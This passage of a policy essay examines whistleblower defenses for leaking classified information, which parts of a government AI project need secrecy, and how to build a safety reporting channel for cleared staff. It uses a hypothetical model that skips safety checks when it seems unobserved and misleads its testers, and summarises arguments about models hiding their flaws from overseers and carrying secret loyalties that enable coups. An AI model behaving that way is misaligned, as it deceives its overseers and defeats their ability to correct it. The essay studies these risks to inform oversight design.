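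In 2017 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, provisionally opposed a public-interest defense. After receiving more than 1,200 responses, it recommended one for anyone charged under the 1989 Act, including officials and journalists (Law Commission, 2020). A defendant would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was in the public interest for the recipient to know the information and for the defendant to disclose it in the way they did. Someone who revealed one important document along with thousands of irrelevant ones could therefore fail the second requirement.

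The commission wanted officials to take their concerns to an independent commissioner rather than straight to a newspaper. Under the proposals in its summary, *Protection of official data*, the commissioner could investigate quickly, compel cooperation and decide what to publish. The commission expected officials to need the defense only in rare cases where that process wasn't enough. Its proposals would also have made the basic offense easier to prove, because prosecutors would no longer have had to show that an official's disclosure caused damage. It also asked Parliament to consider sentences above the current two-year maximum.

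The legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg reported that the government firmly rejected the defense. In its response to a public consultation, *Legislation to counter state threats*, the government later decided not to reform the 1989 Act "at this time". Many respondents had supported the defense, but the government instead promised clearer guidance on internal reporting.

### McBride's guilty plea in Australia

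David McBride, an Australian army lawyer who had served in Afghanistan, complained through official channels and then gave classified documents to the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. In 2017 the broadcaster used them to report possible unlawful killings by Australian special forces. McBride's own complaint, however, was that commanders were investigating soldiers too aggressively for political reasons.

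Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act protects some officials who go public, but not if they reveal intelligence information. McBride dropped a claim under that law in 2022, after the government moved on national-security grounds to keep out his expert evidence. In November 2023 the trial judge ruled that he could not argue to a jury that his duty as an officer included acting in the public interest. He pleaded guilty, and in May 2024 the judge sentenced him to five years and eight months in prison, with at least 27 months to serve before parole.

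A broader defense might still have failed. If it depended on his purpose, prosecutors could have pointed out that he hadn't set out to expose the killings. He would have had a much better case if it depended on the value of what the public learned. His abandoned claim also shows that a statutory protection does little for a defendant who can't use the evidence needed to invoke it.

### European human rights law

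The European Court of Human Rights can rule that a country violated a whistleblower's rights even if national law offers no defense. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the press officer for Moldova's chief prosecutor had given a newspaper genuine letters that suggested politicians were interfering in a prosecution. His office dismissed him, and the court ruled that this violated his rights. It held that officials should normally go first to a superior or another competent body, but may inform the public as a last resort when that is clearly impractical. It considered the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the damage to his employer, his motive, the severity of the penalty and whether he had another effective way to put things right.

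The same approach can protect intelligence staff. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the court ruled against Romania for prosecuting a member of its intelligence service who had revealed unlawful telephone tapping. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), a case about leaked corporate tax documents, it accepted that the public interest can extend beyond illegal acts to lawful but questionable conduct, and to information that contributes to a public debate about possible harm. But these rulings typically come years after the punishment, and employees can't predict how judges will balance so many factors.

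The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive gives clearer protection to people who report breaches of EU law, sometimes including those who go public. But it leaves national rules on classified information in place, so it doesn't authorize anyone to disclose it. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to violations of the Act, but the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The evaluator's project could easily fall outside both laws.

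The Tshwane Principles, which a group of civil-society organizations and academic centers published in 2013, set the broadest standard, but they aren't law anywhere. They recommend protecting officials who disclose certain categories of wrongdoing, including dangers to public health and safety. For other disclosures, they recommend a public-interest defense with factors much like Canada's but no requirement that anyone has committed a crime.

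China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, contains no public-interest defense and extends secrecy protections to "work secrets", official information that isn't a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed.

### Proposals in the United States

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, proposed a "public accountability" defense in 2014. He argued that secret agencies make mistakes like other large organizations, and that leaks sometimes correct errors that internal oversight has missed. His defense would cover people who reasonably believed they were exposing a substantial violation of law, or substantial "systemic error, incompetence, or malfeasance" that was not illegal. They would have to limit the harm and choose a recipient likely to bring the matter to the public.

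In 2020 Tulsi Gabbard, then a congresswoman and later the director of national intelligence, introduced a bill to let Espionage Act defendants argue that they had acted in the public interest. Representative Rashida Tlaib proposed a similar provision as an amendment to the annual defense bill in 2022.

The Espionage Act Reform Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ro Khanna first introduced in 2020, is more modest. It would mainly protect journalists and others who never promised secrecy, and make it easier for staff to take secrets to members of Congress. An employee with a security clearance who went to a newspaper would gain little from it. None of these proposals had become law by late 2026.

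### How the evaluator would fare

Suppose the evaluator worked on a Canadian intelligence project and told a reporter that its model skips safety checks when it seems unobserved. That would probably be special operational information, because it reveals a limitation in a means of analyzing intelligence. Her defense would then fail at the first step, before the court reached the seven factors, because her manager committed no crime.

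She would have a chance only if she reasonably believed there was an offense, for example if her manager had knowingly forged test records and a criminal law covered it. It would then help that she disclosed one finding and no transcripts, and that the training run was close. But she knew of a plausible innocent explanation for the result, and an adversary might exploit the flaw. Both would weaken her defense. She would also have needed to report to the head of her department and, if no reply came, to the review agency, all within two weeks. The exception for death or grievous bodily harm probably wouldn't excuse her from these steps, since starting a training run doesn't itself injure anyone. Even if it did, she would still need a reasonable belief that there was an offense.

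Canadian law could still punish her even if her manager turned out to be right about the long tasks. A separate offense, with a maximum sentence of just under five years, covers information that would be special operational information if it were true. The public-interest defense applies to that offense too, but again only for exposing a crime.

| Rule or proposal | Could danger count without a crime? | Must she try internal channels first? |
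|---|---|---|
| Canada's statute | No | Yes, unless disclosure was necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm |
| Law Commission's proposal | Probably | In most cases, through the new commissioner |
| *Guja* and later European cases | Probably | Yes, unless clearly impractical |
| Tshwane Principles | Yes | For the defense, it is a factor and not a condition |
| Benkler's defense | Yes, if it revealed substantial systemic error | Not one of the main conditions |

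Even under the broader tests, a court would still have to consider the technical dispute and decide whether she had good reason to believe the model was dangerous. She would have to try to prove that she did without the experiment her manager had refused.

Under English law, the evaluator might also argue that she acted to save lives. In *R v Shayler* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that a defendant could in principle plead duress, but Shayler couldn't identify any action about to endanger someone's life. The evaluator couldn't either, because she fears what a later model might do.

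### The case against a defense

Neither a conviction nor an acquittal can make a disclosed secret secret again. If the engineer's account of the escape hatch helps an enemy track the submarine, a jury's verdict won't protect the crew. This is already true under the present law, so it counts against a public-interest defense mainly if the defense would lead more people to disclose, or to disclose more carelessly. Canada's rule gives people who disclose a reason to be careful, because a court counts unnecessary detail and avoidable harm against them.

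Another objection is that jurors can't weigh a secret's value without knowing what else the government knows. Transparency International UK's *Law Commission review on protection of official data* replies that British courts already deal with public-interest tests. American jurors already decide whether a disclosure was potentially damaging, but that is easier than weighing possible harm against a public benefit. Prosecutors might also have to reveal more secrets to answer the defense, as they might if they had to prove harm. The Law Commission wanted to stop requiring proof of damage partly to avoid that problem, but the defense it proposed could bring much of the same evidence back into court.

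The British government's preference for internal reporting is sensible, but it doesn't help an employee whose report goes unanswered, which is why PoliticsHome's *Without protections, spy law reform will criminalise journalists and civil servants* calls a public-interest defense a "safety valve". A defense that requires people to report internally first could also improve internal reporting, because an agency that ignored a warning would know that a jury might hear about it.

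### Does a defense lead to more leaks?

No published study appears to show whether countries with a public-interest defense suffer more leaks. When the Law Commission opposed such a defense in 2017, Open Rights Group's *Law Commission Consultation on Protection of Official Data 2017* (2017) criticized the Commission for not reviewing the results of past cases.

Individual cases suggest that a public-interest defense doesn't guarantee leakers an acquittal. Danish law excuses some disclosures made in the obvious public interest, but a Danish court still imprisoned Frank Grevil, an intelligence officer who gave a newspaper assessments of Iraq's weapons written before the 2003 invasion. Another Danish court acquitted the journalists who published them. In Canada, Cameron Ortis, a police intelligence official convicted in 2023 of passing secrets to people under investigation, argued mainly that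 he had the authority to do so.

Comparing countries doesn't show whether a public-interest defense affects leaking. The United States had the Manning, Snowden and Teixeira leaks without such a defense, but it also has far more cleared staff than Canada or Denmark. Nobody can count the leaks that governments never discovered, either. Comparing Canada before and after it adopted its defense would be little better, because Parliament created the defense in the same 2001 law that rewrote the secrecy offenses, just after the September 11 attacks.

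## How much of an AI project needs to be secret?

Before an AI project starts, a government could weigh the harm and benefit of disclosing each kind of information the project will produce, much as a court applying a public-interest defense does after a disclosure. A powerful model's weights clearly need strong protection, but it is much less clear that a project needs to hide how the model behaves in tests, what rules it is supposed to follow or who gives it orders.

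### The case for secrecy

A model's weights are a file, and someone who copies it gets the result of the training run without paying for the training, and can then remove the model's safeguards. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), weights represent billions of dollars in research, and American officials say foreign intelligence services treat AI as a priority target.

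Training methods may be even more valuable than model weights. Stolen weights give a rival one model, which newer ones will soon overtake, but a better training method could improve every model the rival builds afterward. Methods are also harder to guard, because engineers can memorize them.

Some test results could also help people cause harm. Evaluators can warn that a model can help design a dangerous virus without attaching the model's answers, which readers could use as instructions.

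Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that companies could not protect these secrets on their own, because only a government could provide the isolated facilities, intensive vetting and counterintelligence needed to resist a determined state. In June 2024 he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because a stolen method looks much like one discovered independently.

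Gekker and colleagues broadly agree with him that government help is needed. They estimate that a company could defend itself against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones in two to three years. Defending against states with billion-dollar budgets would take at least five years and require active support from national-security agencies. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, so they could profit if governments took their advice. They disclose this, and RAND, the research organization that reviewed the paper, asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

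Insiders have already stolen secrets from technology companies. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking AI files while secretly working for Chinese companies. He allegedly evaded detection by copying the files into a notes app, converting them to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account (SFist, *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google*, 2024). A jury convicted him in January 2026.

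### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Executives often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty.

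Officials quickly presented the arrest as a national-security matter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in the department's press release that the intelligence agencies were committed to protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

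The evidence of spying looks weaker than those statements suggested. In November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier kept the engineer in jail as a flight risk, said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered his release on a $1 million bond on November 24.

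It is also unclear how much Alfozan learned, if he did what prosecutors allege. The L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card in the conference-room device. Prosecutors later said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the complaint doesn't explain what he wanted the recordings for. His trial is due to begin on January 20, though the defense plans to seek a delay.

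Even a conviction on the present charge would show only that Alfozan secretly recorded his employer's meetings. That would still be a serious security failure, and government rules might have prevented it. Those rules generally ban personal electronics from rooms used for classified meetings, and Alfozan, a permanent resident, could not have obtained a security clearance because he isn't a citizen. But the citizenship rule would also exclude many honest AI researchers, and clearances did not stop Jack Teixeira or the Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

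A company could search its conference rooms for recorders and adopt most of the measures that Gekker and colleagues recommend for protecting weights, such as tamper-resistant hardware and better background checks, without hiding its safety tests. It could still publish a great deal about how its models behave.

### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secret development in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to automate further research, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

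In that situation, Kokotajlo argues, only a few dozen people would be checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Some flaws would lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing those flaws, and once systems were more capable than their overseers, one such flaw could be catastrophic. He therefore thinks the most likely result is a very powerful, untrustworthy system that the project's leaders believe is safe.

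He also expects the leaders to tell the president early. If they didn't, a whistleblower could alarm the White House into stopping the project. A president who already supported the project would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that check. A project's leaders might train systems to be loyal to them personally, perhaps in ways that tests don't reveal, or keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Secrecy makes both easier, because fewer people can notice and object.

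### Do the arguments hold up?

Both sides want to protect model weights from theft, but they disagree about whether the rest of an AI project needs to be secret. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal an American company's weights, and he wants to keep weights away from terrorists. The Forethought report also recommends strong security, partly because an intruder could tamper with a model's loyalties.

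Kokotajlo's argument depends heavily on the claim that rivals will find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is mostly right, although a few congressional leaders did know, and it shows that secrecy can work better against a project's overseers than against its enemies. But other programs have stayed secret longer, such as the F-117 stealth aircraft, which the Air Force flew for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. A rival may also learn that a project exists, and roughly what it can do, without learning how to copy it. So the claim is fairly convincing about a model's general abilities and much less so about training methods.

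He also claims that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety evidence. That number is a guess, and each extra reviewer probably adds less than the last. Just three outsiders changed the public explanation of the Hugging Face attack after six days at OpenAI, and three physicists with access to secret designs helped settle the dispute over nuclear weapons in fires. But small groups may be less reliable when experts disagree about what a test measures, which is common in AI safety.

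To get those reviewers, Kokotajlo proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally. Some of them would surely be careless or work for a foreign government. Even without the weights, they could do damage by training a rival model on the models' answers or getting them to give dangerous instructions. A project could reduce that risk by admitting fewer people and blocking certain topics. Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let bad actors learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident in any particular set of policies.

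Secrecy could make a country less safe from its rivals, although its supporters assume the opposite. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a standoff in which countries restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This works only if security is strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for governments to see one another's progress. If a project were perfectly hidden, a rival might assume the worst and attack early. Nobody knows whether such a standoff would be stable, and Barnett and Scher favor an international halt to advanced AI development instead.

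The worry about coups applies only to AI systems far more independent than an ordinary office assistant, and publicity would help only if someone could act on it. Defenders of secrecy can reply that Congress could oversee a classified project without telling the public. That reply is less reassuring because the 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard's office took eight months to reach a handful of lawmakers.

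### How much does the government overclassify?

The case for secrecy also depends on officials hiding only what needs hiding. Many officials have said that the government classifies too much, but the figures they give are mostly impressions.

A commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported to Congress in 1997 that views on the scale of overclassification differed enormously. It quoted Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan, who estimated that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. It also cited a 1995 paper in which the Defense Department's inspector general called the department's classification process fundamentally sound.

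When pressed by lawmakers at a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, put overclassification at about 50 percent. William Leonard, then the director of ISOO, the office that supervises the classification system, thought it was higher. Both knew the system well, but they were answering a question on the spot, not reporting a study. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been classified, but his estimate is based only on his own reading about one subject.

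A 2006 audit by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) provides better evidence. Agencies had withdrawn more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives, and ISOO examined 1,353 of them. It judged that 64 percent clearly met the standard for classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. But these were mostly old records that agencies had singled out for withdrawal, so the share of new documents that meet the standard could be quite different.

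In its first two decades, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel released more information from roughly seven in ten of the documents it ruled on. This suggests that agencies often withhold information they could release. But these cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens overall, because people choose which refusals to appeal and many of the documents were decades old.

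None of these figures can predict what share of an AI project's secrets would be unnecessary. They also count documents without regard to importance, and one wrongly classified test result might matter far more than a thousand trivial documents. Still, officials who disagree about the amount of unnecessary secrecy mostly agree that the government classifies too much rather than too little. Officials have good reason to lean toward secrecy, since they could be blamed for the damage if they release too much but rarely hear about it when they withhold too much.

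### Sorting the project's information

If officials tend to classify when in doubt, a project would do better to decide in advance what it expects to publish. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Information | Cost of disclosure | Gain from outside review | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high: nobody can recall a copied file | Moderate, and monitored access provides most of it | Secret |
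| Training methods | High: a rival could use them for years | High if a method affects the model's honesty, otherwise low | Secret, but open to cleared outside reviewers |
| Dangerous-capability details | Very high for working instructions, lower for overall scores | High for scores and test design, low for instructions | Publish scores, withhold instructions |
| Alignment test results (whether the model behaves as intended) | Usually low, but higher if they show how to manipulate a model in use | Very high | Publish, without details that help an attacker |
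| Incident reports | High until someone fixes the flaw, then usually low | Very high | Tell those affected immediately, publish later |
| The model's intended rules | Usually low, but higher for military uses | High | Publish |
| Chain of command | Low for offices and powers, higher for the names of staff | High | Publish who can give which orders |

It is hard to decide whether training methods should be secret, because the same fact can matter for both speed and safety. Suppose a project finds that rewarding a model for brief reasoning makes training much cheaper but also teaches the model to conceal what it is doing. Outside researchers would need to know about the reward to judge that danger properly, but a rival would also want to know about it. Cleared reviewers could examine the method, but there would be few of them, and the project would probably help choose them.

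Alignment results are easier to publish for a model in a laboratory than for one in service. The project in the evaluator example could publish how often its model skips safety checks and withhold which signs of monitoring the model responds to. But if the model already guarded a military network, an attacker could learn from even the general finding to look for those signs. The project could avoid most of that risk by taking the model out of service, which may be the right response to the finding anyway.

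A dangerous-capability score is safer to release than the model's answers on the test, but it can still do harm. If one model does far better than others on a test of biological weapons knowledge, a terrorist learns which one to use. The public also learns that the model needs better safeguards, and this benefit probably outweighs the risk when the model is already on sale and people can test it for themselves.

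The difficulty with incident reports is deciding when to publish them. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish. An AI model's bad behavior may have no reliable fix, so a promise to publish after the fix could mean never publishing. A set deadline would help, with an extension only if someone outside the project agreed to it. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat and incident information as their second most important priority, although they mainly meant sharing through trusted channels between companies and government.

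OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the rules they intend their commercial models to follow. Publishing a military model's rules could help an enemy predict what it would do, so a project might have to keep the model's combat instructions secret. The project could still reveal whether the model must refuse illegal orders and whose orders the model follows if officials disagree. Published rules would offer little protection against a secret loyalty unless outsiders could also test whether the model obeyed them.

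The chain of command looks easier to publish. The United States acknowledges that the president alone can order a nuclear launch, but keeps the codes secret. An AI project could disclose which official can approve a training run, overrule a safety team or change the model's rules, without revealing passwords or the names of junior staff.

Deciding item by item what to classify can still release too much. A test score, the date of a training run and the amount of computing it used might each be harmless, but a rival could use them together to work out how efficient the project's methods are. American classification rules already allow officials to classify such combinations. The rules address a legitimate worry, but an official could use them to withhold nearly everything, because almost any fact about a model can be combined with another. That would be harder if the official had to write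 down what a particular combination would reveal and an outsider with a security clearance could check the explanation.

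## How could a safety reporting channel for cleared staff be built?

The evaluator in the invented example needs someone with a clearance, technical skill and computing time to rerun her test within two weeks, and someone with the power to postpone the training run if she is right. She doesn't need the public to learn what she found. Several federal agencies already have procedures for staff who think a technical decision is unsafe. All of them are too slow for her, but they contain most of the parts a faster channel would need.

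### The nuclear regulator's panels

Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, can file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already settled. A separate process covers drafts. A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally, then files a form explaining the disputed position and what could happen if the agency keeps it.
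2. A program manager screens the filing and may try to broker a quick settlement.
3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the employee can supply. As far as possible, nobody who helped form the disputed position may serve.
4. The panel reads records, interviews people and reports. It can consult outside experts, such as a national laboratory.
5. A senior manager decides, normally the head of the office that issued the disputed document. The panel's findings don't bind that manager.
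6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can file but can't appeal.

An employee who wants to stay unnamed can ask a manager to file the opinion and relay messages as a surrogate. Filings can include classified information, which is handled under the usual rules.

The agency aims to decide on a filing within 135 business days and to resolve an appeal within another 77, about ten months in all. It once let a plant run for up to 62 days with only one emergency diesel generator available, and staff filed against the approval (Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*). Even if they had filed on the first day, the current target date for a decision would have fallen about four months after the 62 days ended.

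Another case concerned how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris from a burst pipe could clog a reactor's cooling pumps. The director of the reactor office appointed a review panel in November 2008 (Leeds, 2008, in *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). The case was on appeal by July 2009, according to the case file, which the NRC (2010) made public in June 2010.

Dissenters don't always want more caution. After a 2017 inspection of the Cooper plant in Nebraska, a staff member argued that five violations the agency had cited were based on requirements that didn't exist. The panel apparently agreed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*.

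Many NRC staff distrust the process. Only 15 percent said they would use it to raise a safety concern, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the agency. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of staff who had raised formal objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterward, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, but the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about reviews.

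The agency's own assessments found this fear in 1987, 1989 and 1994, according to a later audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General. In January 2018 the agency circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisal by Renee Pedersen, who had managed the program for many years (Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). Congress then required a progress report on the follow-up, and the NRC submitted one. Any AI project that copied the panels and simply announced a ban on reprisal should expect the same reluctance.

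### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department's process for technical concerns about the environment, safety and health is open to anyone working on a department project, including employees of contractors and subcontractors. The department's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011) lets an under secretary stop work until a facility is safe. The manager who decides a case needs the under secretary's agreement to depart from a panel's recommendation.

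The standard schedule allows about 90 working days to reach a decision. If a filing describes imminent danger, the department must alert line managers at once while it screens it. But the panel can consist of one person, and confidential filings have to go through a separate employee program.

If this process had existed in the 1970s, it would have been a good fit for Robert Peurifoy's warning about nuclear weapons in fires. It probably wouldn't have fit Roy Woodruff's complaint, because he objected to claims about how well the X-ray laser worked, not to a danger it posed. The evaluator's finding could be about performance or safety, because her model's false reports are a performance problem until someone relies on the model for something dangerous. An AI channel should therefore explicitly cover models that mislead their testers.

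### A cleared board outside the department

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites but is not part of the department. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates, as Hastings-Woodhouse explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

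Board members and staff with clearances can inspect the sites and read secret documents. The board then publishes its recommendations without classified details, and the energy secretary has to respond but doesn't have to accept them. The public can then learn that independent experts see a problem at a weapons plant without learning how the weapons work.

The board depends on the department for access to information and facilities, and in 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed this access. The board objected, and Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the following year. An AI board would need the same right in its founding statute, because otherwise a project could decide which of its failures the board saw.

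### The State Department's dissent channel

The State Department created its dissent channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American staff who disagree with a policy can write to the secretary's policy planning office without their superiors' approval, and the office must send them a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, 23 diplomats there used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left.

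The channel guarantees only a reply. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes procedures that report a disagreement to leaders from those that try to resolve it, and argues that technical disputes need the second kind. That seems right for the evaluator, because even a thoughtful letter from the project's director would not settle her disagreement with her manager over a test that someone could run again.

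### Challenging the classification

If the evaluator thought her finding shouldn't be secret, she could formally challenge its classification. Federal rules give an agency 60 days to answer. If it hasn't answered after 120 days, she can take the challenge to an interagency appeals panel, which has a backlog. Agencies reported several hundred formal challenges a year in the mid-2010s and overturned a substantial minority of the classifications, so the procedure has some value. But winning would only free her to talk about the model, and wouldn't require anyone to test it.

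### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these procedures in her design for a government project to build artificial general intelligence. Her plan relies first on required reports, so reporting doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to speak up. Technical teams would report regularly, such as every quarter. They would also report each time the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying capabilities. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the one for stopping work, to give leaders time to think.

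For urgent dangers, she proposes a message system modeled on CRITIC, which the government has used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. In her version, the National Security Agency could send a warning to the president and the relevant project teams at the same time.

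Staff with less urgent concerns could use a dissent process that must resolve the dispute. A panel would review the case, and the employee could stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent them, and could appeal the decision. She suggests that the project's internal audit team could supply the panel. Its members would know the project well but would also work for it. She also raises the option of having a special inspector general with technical staff audit the project, and that office would be more independent.

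Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by asking a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on that duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the pause might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

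A civilian board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would make the final decision. Before each major stage, including the start of a training run, the project would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the stage is safe. The board could approve the stage only by a supermajority. In the evaluator example, the manager would have to persuade the board that the next run was safe, so the evaluator wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous.

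That reversal is the design's best feature and also its most contentious. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models before training them, and she concludes that pauses are likely. An official who thinks a rival is a few months behind would see a rule that could stop the project indefinitely. A narrower version could require a full safety case only for the largest training runs and let staff concerns trigger a short, focused review of the others.

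### Who may report, and on what belief?

Everyone with access to the project should be able to file a report, including contractors, visiting government staff and people who have just lost their jobs. Contractors' employees should also be able to appeal, since they might do most of the work. The office that receives the reports would need access to every compartment so that it could connect the evaluator's complaint with the missing timestamps that puzzled the other engineer.

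The law protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show for a model still in testing. The Energy Department asks for a "reasonable probability" of significant harm. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. Almost any sincere worry could meet that standard. This would be a problem if meeting it let people go to newspapers or stop a training run, but it is much less of a problem for confidential reports to cleared reviewers, who would need only an afternoon to assess a weak one.

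A channel could use separate standards for hearing a concern and for delaying work. Reviewers would hear a concern if it reflected a reasonable belief with some supporting evidence. To delay a training run, they would have to find that the concern was plausible, that more testing could help settle it, and that the harm might be hard to undo.

### Reviewers who can run the experiment

A law creating the channel should name the reviewers as authorized recipients. The project would grant them access before any dispute began, so it couldn't later keep out a particular expert. A standing pool of about 15 people would probably include three without a conflict of interest. Some could come from the government's AI testing center and the national laboratories, and others from independent groups such as METR. The employee should be able to choose one of the three, as NRC staff usually can.

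The panel also needs its own computing time. The evaluator's manager won by refusing to let her rerun the test, and he could block the panel in the same way if it had to ask him for machines.

The number of tests the panel can run affects whether it can reach a conclusion. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the model skips its checks in 4 percent of monitored tasks and 12 percent of unmonitored tasks of equal length. If the panel can run only 50 tasks of each kind, a gap that size could plausibly be due to chance. With 200 of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A project could therefore comply with every rule and still give the panel too few tests.

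### Deadlines that count back from the training run

If the panel's deadline is counted from the date a concern is filed, its review can finish after the decision it was meant to inform. For an AI project, the panel should report a few days before the planned start of the run. The law also has to specify what happens if the panel misses that deadline. Letting the run go ahead automatically would reward project leaders for stalling, while holding it indefinitely would let any employee stop it by filing a complicated concern.

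A reasonable compromise would be to delay the run for up to five working days while the panel finishes. A longer delay would require a board vote. The project could still prepare data and machines during the delay, so it would often lose less time than the full length of the delay.

### Protecting clearances and providing lawyers

The project should not be able to revoke or suspend the employee's clearance while her case is open unless an official outside the agency agrees. If investigators found evidence that she was spying, they could cut off her access immediately, but she would keep her pay, and the outside official would review the evidence within days. *Egan* left Congress free to create this kind of review. The agency would take longer to remove a real spy from its payroll, but it could still protect its secrets just as quickly.

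The Office of Special Counsel, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, says it is "untested" whether existing whistleblower law protects people who use dissent channels. A new law should settle that by protecting people from the moment they file, whether or not they turn out to be right. Managers should also have to justify giving a poor performance review to anyone who has recently filed, since NRC staff complained about poor reviews more than about missed promotions.

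The channel would need a list of cleared lawyers whom the government pays but the project doesn't supervise. An agency should not be able to revoke a lawyer's clearance because she took an unwelcome case. There is a partial precedent in the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Since a 2015 law, it has kept a list of outside experts, mostly lawyers, who are eligible for access to classified information and can advise it on difficult cases. These experts don't represent a client, but the list shows that the government can arrange access before a dispute begins.

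### What Congress and the public would receive

The channel's office should tell the intelligence and armed services committees about each filing within a day and send them the full classified file when the case closes. It should report to the committees directly so that no director could hold up a complaint, as happened in the 2025 case about Tulsi Gabbard's office.

Automatic notice could also frighten staff who don't want politicians to know their names. When a House committee demanded the Kabul diplomats' message in 2023, the State Department resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage dissent. It eventually let lawmakers read a version without the names. An AI channel could leave out names from the start, and identify an employee only if she agreed.

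The panel should write and publish a short unclassified summary of each closed case within a fixed period. The project would be tempted to leave out embarrassing details if it wrote the summary. If even a summary would help an attacker, the panel could publish only the type of concern, the decision and the reason for withholding the rest.

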